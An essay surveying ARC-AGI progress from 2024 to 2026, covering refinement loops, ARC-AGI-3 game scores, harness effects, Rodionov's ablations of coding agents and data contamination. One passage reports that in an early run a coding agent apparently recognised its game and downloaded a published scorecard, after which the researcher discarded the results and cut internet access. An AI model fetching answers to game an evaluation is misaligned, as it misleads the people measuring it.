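ARC Prize named 2025 the year of the refinement loop. In a typical loop, a language model reads a puzzle's examples and proposes a rule. A checker applies the rule to the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. The model then uses any mistakes to revise the rule, and this repeats until the rule reproduces every example output. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 percentage points without changing the model, at 38 times the cost.

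The main choice in designing such a loop is the language in which the rules are written, and two solvers that won prizes in 2025 chose differently. Pang's solver writes rules in Python and builds up a library of useful functions, while Berman's writes rules in English. A computer can run a Python rule on the examples, and a single wrong cell refutes it. An English rule needs an interpreter, usually another language model, so a wrong output may come from the interpreter rather than the rule.

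OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, but in December 2024 Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought, each a natural-language program for solving the puzzle, probably with another model judging which ones looked promising. He considered this a real advance on earlier language models, which in his view could only fetch and apply programs stored in training. But a chain of thought can't be executed like code, so Chollet warned that the judging model had no direct test of these programs and might go wrong on unfamiliar puzzles.

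If he was right, o3's cost is what one would expect of a guided search. It produced 6 answers per puzzle at the cheaper setting and 1,024 at the expensive one, about 170 times as many. Each extra bit of program length doubles the search, so the expensive setting reaches programs about 7 bits longer, which added about 12 percentage points to the score.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) interpret later models in the same way in *ARC Prize 2025*. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a more expensive mode, used 138,000. They describe the longer chains as longer programs. MDL uses length in a different sense, because the length of a rule is that of its final version and excludes the trial and error that makes up much of a long chain of thought.

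Chollet and colleagues count both test-time training and CompressARC as "refinement loops". Test-time training, which NVARC used to win the 2025 contest, uses gradient descent to adjust a pretrained network on the examples of the puzzle it has to solve. CompressARC starts from random weights instead. Both refine fitted weights, so the success of refinement loops in general is not evidence for symbolic models.

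### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, requires the solver to collect its own data. It consists of 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and which new rules each level introduces. Only 25 of the games are public, with 183 levels between them.

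The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and took as each level's baseline the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is h and an agent completes the level in a actions, the agent scores

(h/a)²

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the marks. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first level scores at most 4.8 per cent. A player can think for as long as it likes between actions, which makes the score a measure of how much experience the player needs.

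Leading models scored below 1 per cent at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, and traced the failures to how each model compressed what it saw. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a compact theory that was wrong. In one game, it finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, and it never recovered. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several others but did not commit to it.

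The teleport theory is the kind of shortcut that MDL cannot detect. It was short and good enough for the first level, so only data from a different level could count against it.

Much of the later improvement came from letting models remember more. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes, while its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of similar changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results under both harnesses.

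| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal gives the figures for the last three models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100 per cent. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

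GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually compact. For one game it invented a shorthand in which `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize describes the shorthand as a symbolic model of the game, although it was not a full programming language and no computer ran it.

### Agents that write a program for each game

Some researchers have asked language models to write the model of the game as code. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, a workspace in which to write a Python copy of whatever game it was playing. The agent works in a cycle:

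1. It plays, and the system records every screen.
2. It writes or corrects the Python copy, then runs a program that replays its past actions in the copy and compares each predicted screen with the recorded one.
3. It rewrites the copy to make it simpler, replacing special cases with shared rules.
4. It plans a sequence of actions inside the copy and carries them out in the real game, stopping at the first screen that differs from the prediction.

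The simplification step is Rodionov's practical substitute for MDL. The cycle resembles a two-part code, although no bits are counted. Simplification shortens the model, and replay exposes the data that the model fails to predict. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 41.29 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 58.12 per cent with GPT-5.5.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) also has a language model write a Python model of each game and check it against recorded moves, but it concentrates on exploration instead of simplicity. The system tallies the results of each action on each type of object. If the same action on the same type of object has had different results, the model of the game must be missing a distinction, and the agent goes back to test it. The system scored 84.3 per cent on the public games with GPT-5.5, which scored 0.5 per cent by itself, and 78.4 per cent with Claude Opus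 4.8.

Without the tally, the Opus version fell to 58.2 per cent. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects of its actions and the reduced one 449. The reduced system's programs still reproduced 96.4 per cent of the effects it had seen. It described its data nearly as well as the full system, but it had collected worse data. MDL can be used to choose among models of data already collected, but not to decide which experiment an agent should try next.

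### Which parts of the agent matter

Rodionov's original agent combined an executable model, simplification and replay checks, so its score could not show which of them helped. In July 2026 he separated them. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent, each of which adds something to the one before:

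- **Textual:** the agent keeps a written description of the game.
- **Executable:** it must also maintain a Python model of the game and a planning program, in whatever form it likes.
- **Simplification:** it also receives regular prompts to simplify its model and its planner.
- **Verification:** it also receives a fixed structure for its code, and programs that replay its past actions and compare every cell of every predicted screen with the recording.

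All four versions could write and run Python at any time. Even the textual agent could write a quick script to solve a level; it just wasn't required to maintain a full model. Each version played each of the 25 public games once, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Rodionov later repeated the comparison for the textual and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol and a slightly improved harness.

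| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

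On average over the first four rows, requiring an executable model lowered the score by 1.8 points, adding simplification raised it by 4.0, and adding verification raised it by another 4.5. The choice of model and reasoning effort had a much larger effect. The average over the four versions was 34.4 with GPT-5.4 at high effort and 72.5 with GPT-5.5 at extra high.

The requirement to maintain a program seems to have taken effort that GPT-5.5 could have spent on playing. Simplification helped in three of the four settings but lowered the score by 2.9 points with the weakest model. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might damage a half-formed model of the game. The drop may also have occurred because the simplification version had no exact check on its predictions. Its prompts encouraged a shorter model, but nothing measured the shorter model's errors.

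The verification version has both halves of a two-part code, and it came first in all four settings. If the versions were equally good, the chance of the same one coming first every time would be 1 in 64. Rodionov added the fixed structure and several helper programs at the same time as replay, so the advantage can't be credited to replay alone. He also didn't test verification without simplification, so the experiment doesn't show whether a preference for shorter programs still helps an agent that checks every prediction.

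Any one difference of a few points between settings means little. In one setting the verification agent scored 4.76 on a game where it scored between 47.6 and 100 in the others. One such failure lowers the average over 25 games by up to 3.8 points, about as much as simplification raised it.

The extra steps were also expensive. Token use, weighted by price, averaged 78 million over the 25 games for the textual version, 74 million for the executable version, 151 million for simplification and 195 million for verification.

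The gap between the versions narrowed with GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the textual agent completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. The verification agent completed them in 7,758 actions but used more than three times as many tokens as the textual agent. Rodionov concludes that a strong enough model did not need the executable model, the simplification or the replay checks to finish the public games efficiently.

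### Fitted networks or written programs?

The record supports two readings, and on one of them fitted networks were enough. Every system that scored above 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 used a language model trained by gradient descent, and in Rodionov's comparison a better network improved results several times as much as any of the added steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the hidden games with no way to run code. It scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none.

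The other reading is that networks succeeded because they learned to write and test programs. Chollet and his colleagues had presented program search as the missing ingredient, and many of the best systems use it. In Frieder's contest entry, several agents write and test transformation programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and another then inspects the programs and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining networks with symbols, took GPT-6 Astra's notes as support for that position. But he adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust its symbolic models are.

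The readings differ mainly over whether a rule written in words or shorthand counts as a program when a network carries it out. If it does, GPT-6 Astra ran programs, with a fitted network as the interpreter. If only code that a computer executes counts, the adapter results show that a strong network could play these games almost perfectly without running any. Code may still have helped weaker models. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs's agent, which led the ARC-AGI-3 contest in June 2026, used a small language model that played by writing and running Python, while the agents in second and third place chose their actions directly. Tufa Labs also found that the model did better when left to improvise than when given hand-made tools.

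The record fits the modest version of Chollet's argument well. His textbook proposed that a network should guide a search for discrete programs, and a language model does this when it drafts Python and corrects it against the examples. The record also counters the objection that program search takes too much computation. Frieder's system runs for twelve hours on four modest graphics cards, which is about 12 minutes on one card for each of the 240 hidden puzzles.

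These scores don't support the stronger proposal, to replace fitted networks with compact symbolic models as Ndea hopes to do. The best purely symbolic result on ARC-AGI-2 is AlexNot's 13.33 per cent. The record also provides little evidence about MDL. None of the high-scoring systems measures the length of its programs, and Rodionov's simplification prompts, the closest thing to a test of the principle, produced a small gain while doubling token use.

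### What a final score leaves out

A high score may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the version of o3 it tested on 75 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This is allowed, since those puzzles are meant to teach the basic ideas, but it makes o3's score harder to interpret. In a later ARC Prize test that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses, so it had evidently seen many puzzles in this format. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the 2025 contest winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. A solver can therefore learn a new puzzle from three examples and still depend on a very large number of earlier ones.

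The same problem affects the public games of ARC-AGI-3, which came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Rodionov's early runs, the agent appears to have identified the game it was playing and downloaded a published scorecard. He threw out the results from that set-up, hid the games' names and cut off the agent's internet access, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens. His results and those of Courtis and colleagues come from public games, so they are not comparable with scores on the hidden ones.

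Scores on the same games can also come from different test setups. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison used GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter (99.9 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol's score without it (7.8 per cent). When both models use the standard harness, the gap is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. That is still a large improvement, but by ARC Prize's own figures the harness accounts for more than a third of the headline difference.

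Cost is another difference. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817, or at least $170 a game, since there are at most 110 games outside the public set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game. On the public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Rodionov's agent at 99.0 per cent for $400, or $16 a game, and Tycho, another agent that builds executable models, at 100 per cent for $2,986.

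Small solvers trained from scratch remain well behind but are improving quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored about 4 per cent with 76,000 parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises its answer, scored 8 per cent and won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. Vakde's 67-cent Transformer scored 7 per cent. Faisal reports that in 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. That is more than the 2025 winner scored on the private puzzles, but Frieder's entry, which used a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, scored 87.22 per cent on the same public leaderboard.
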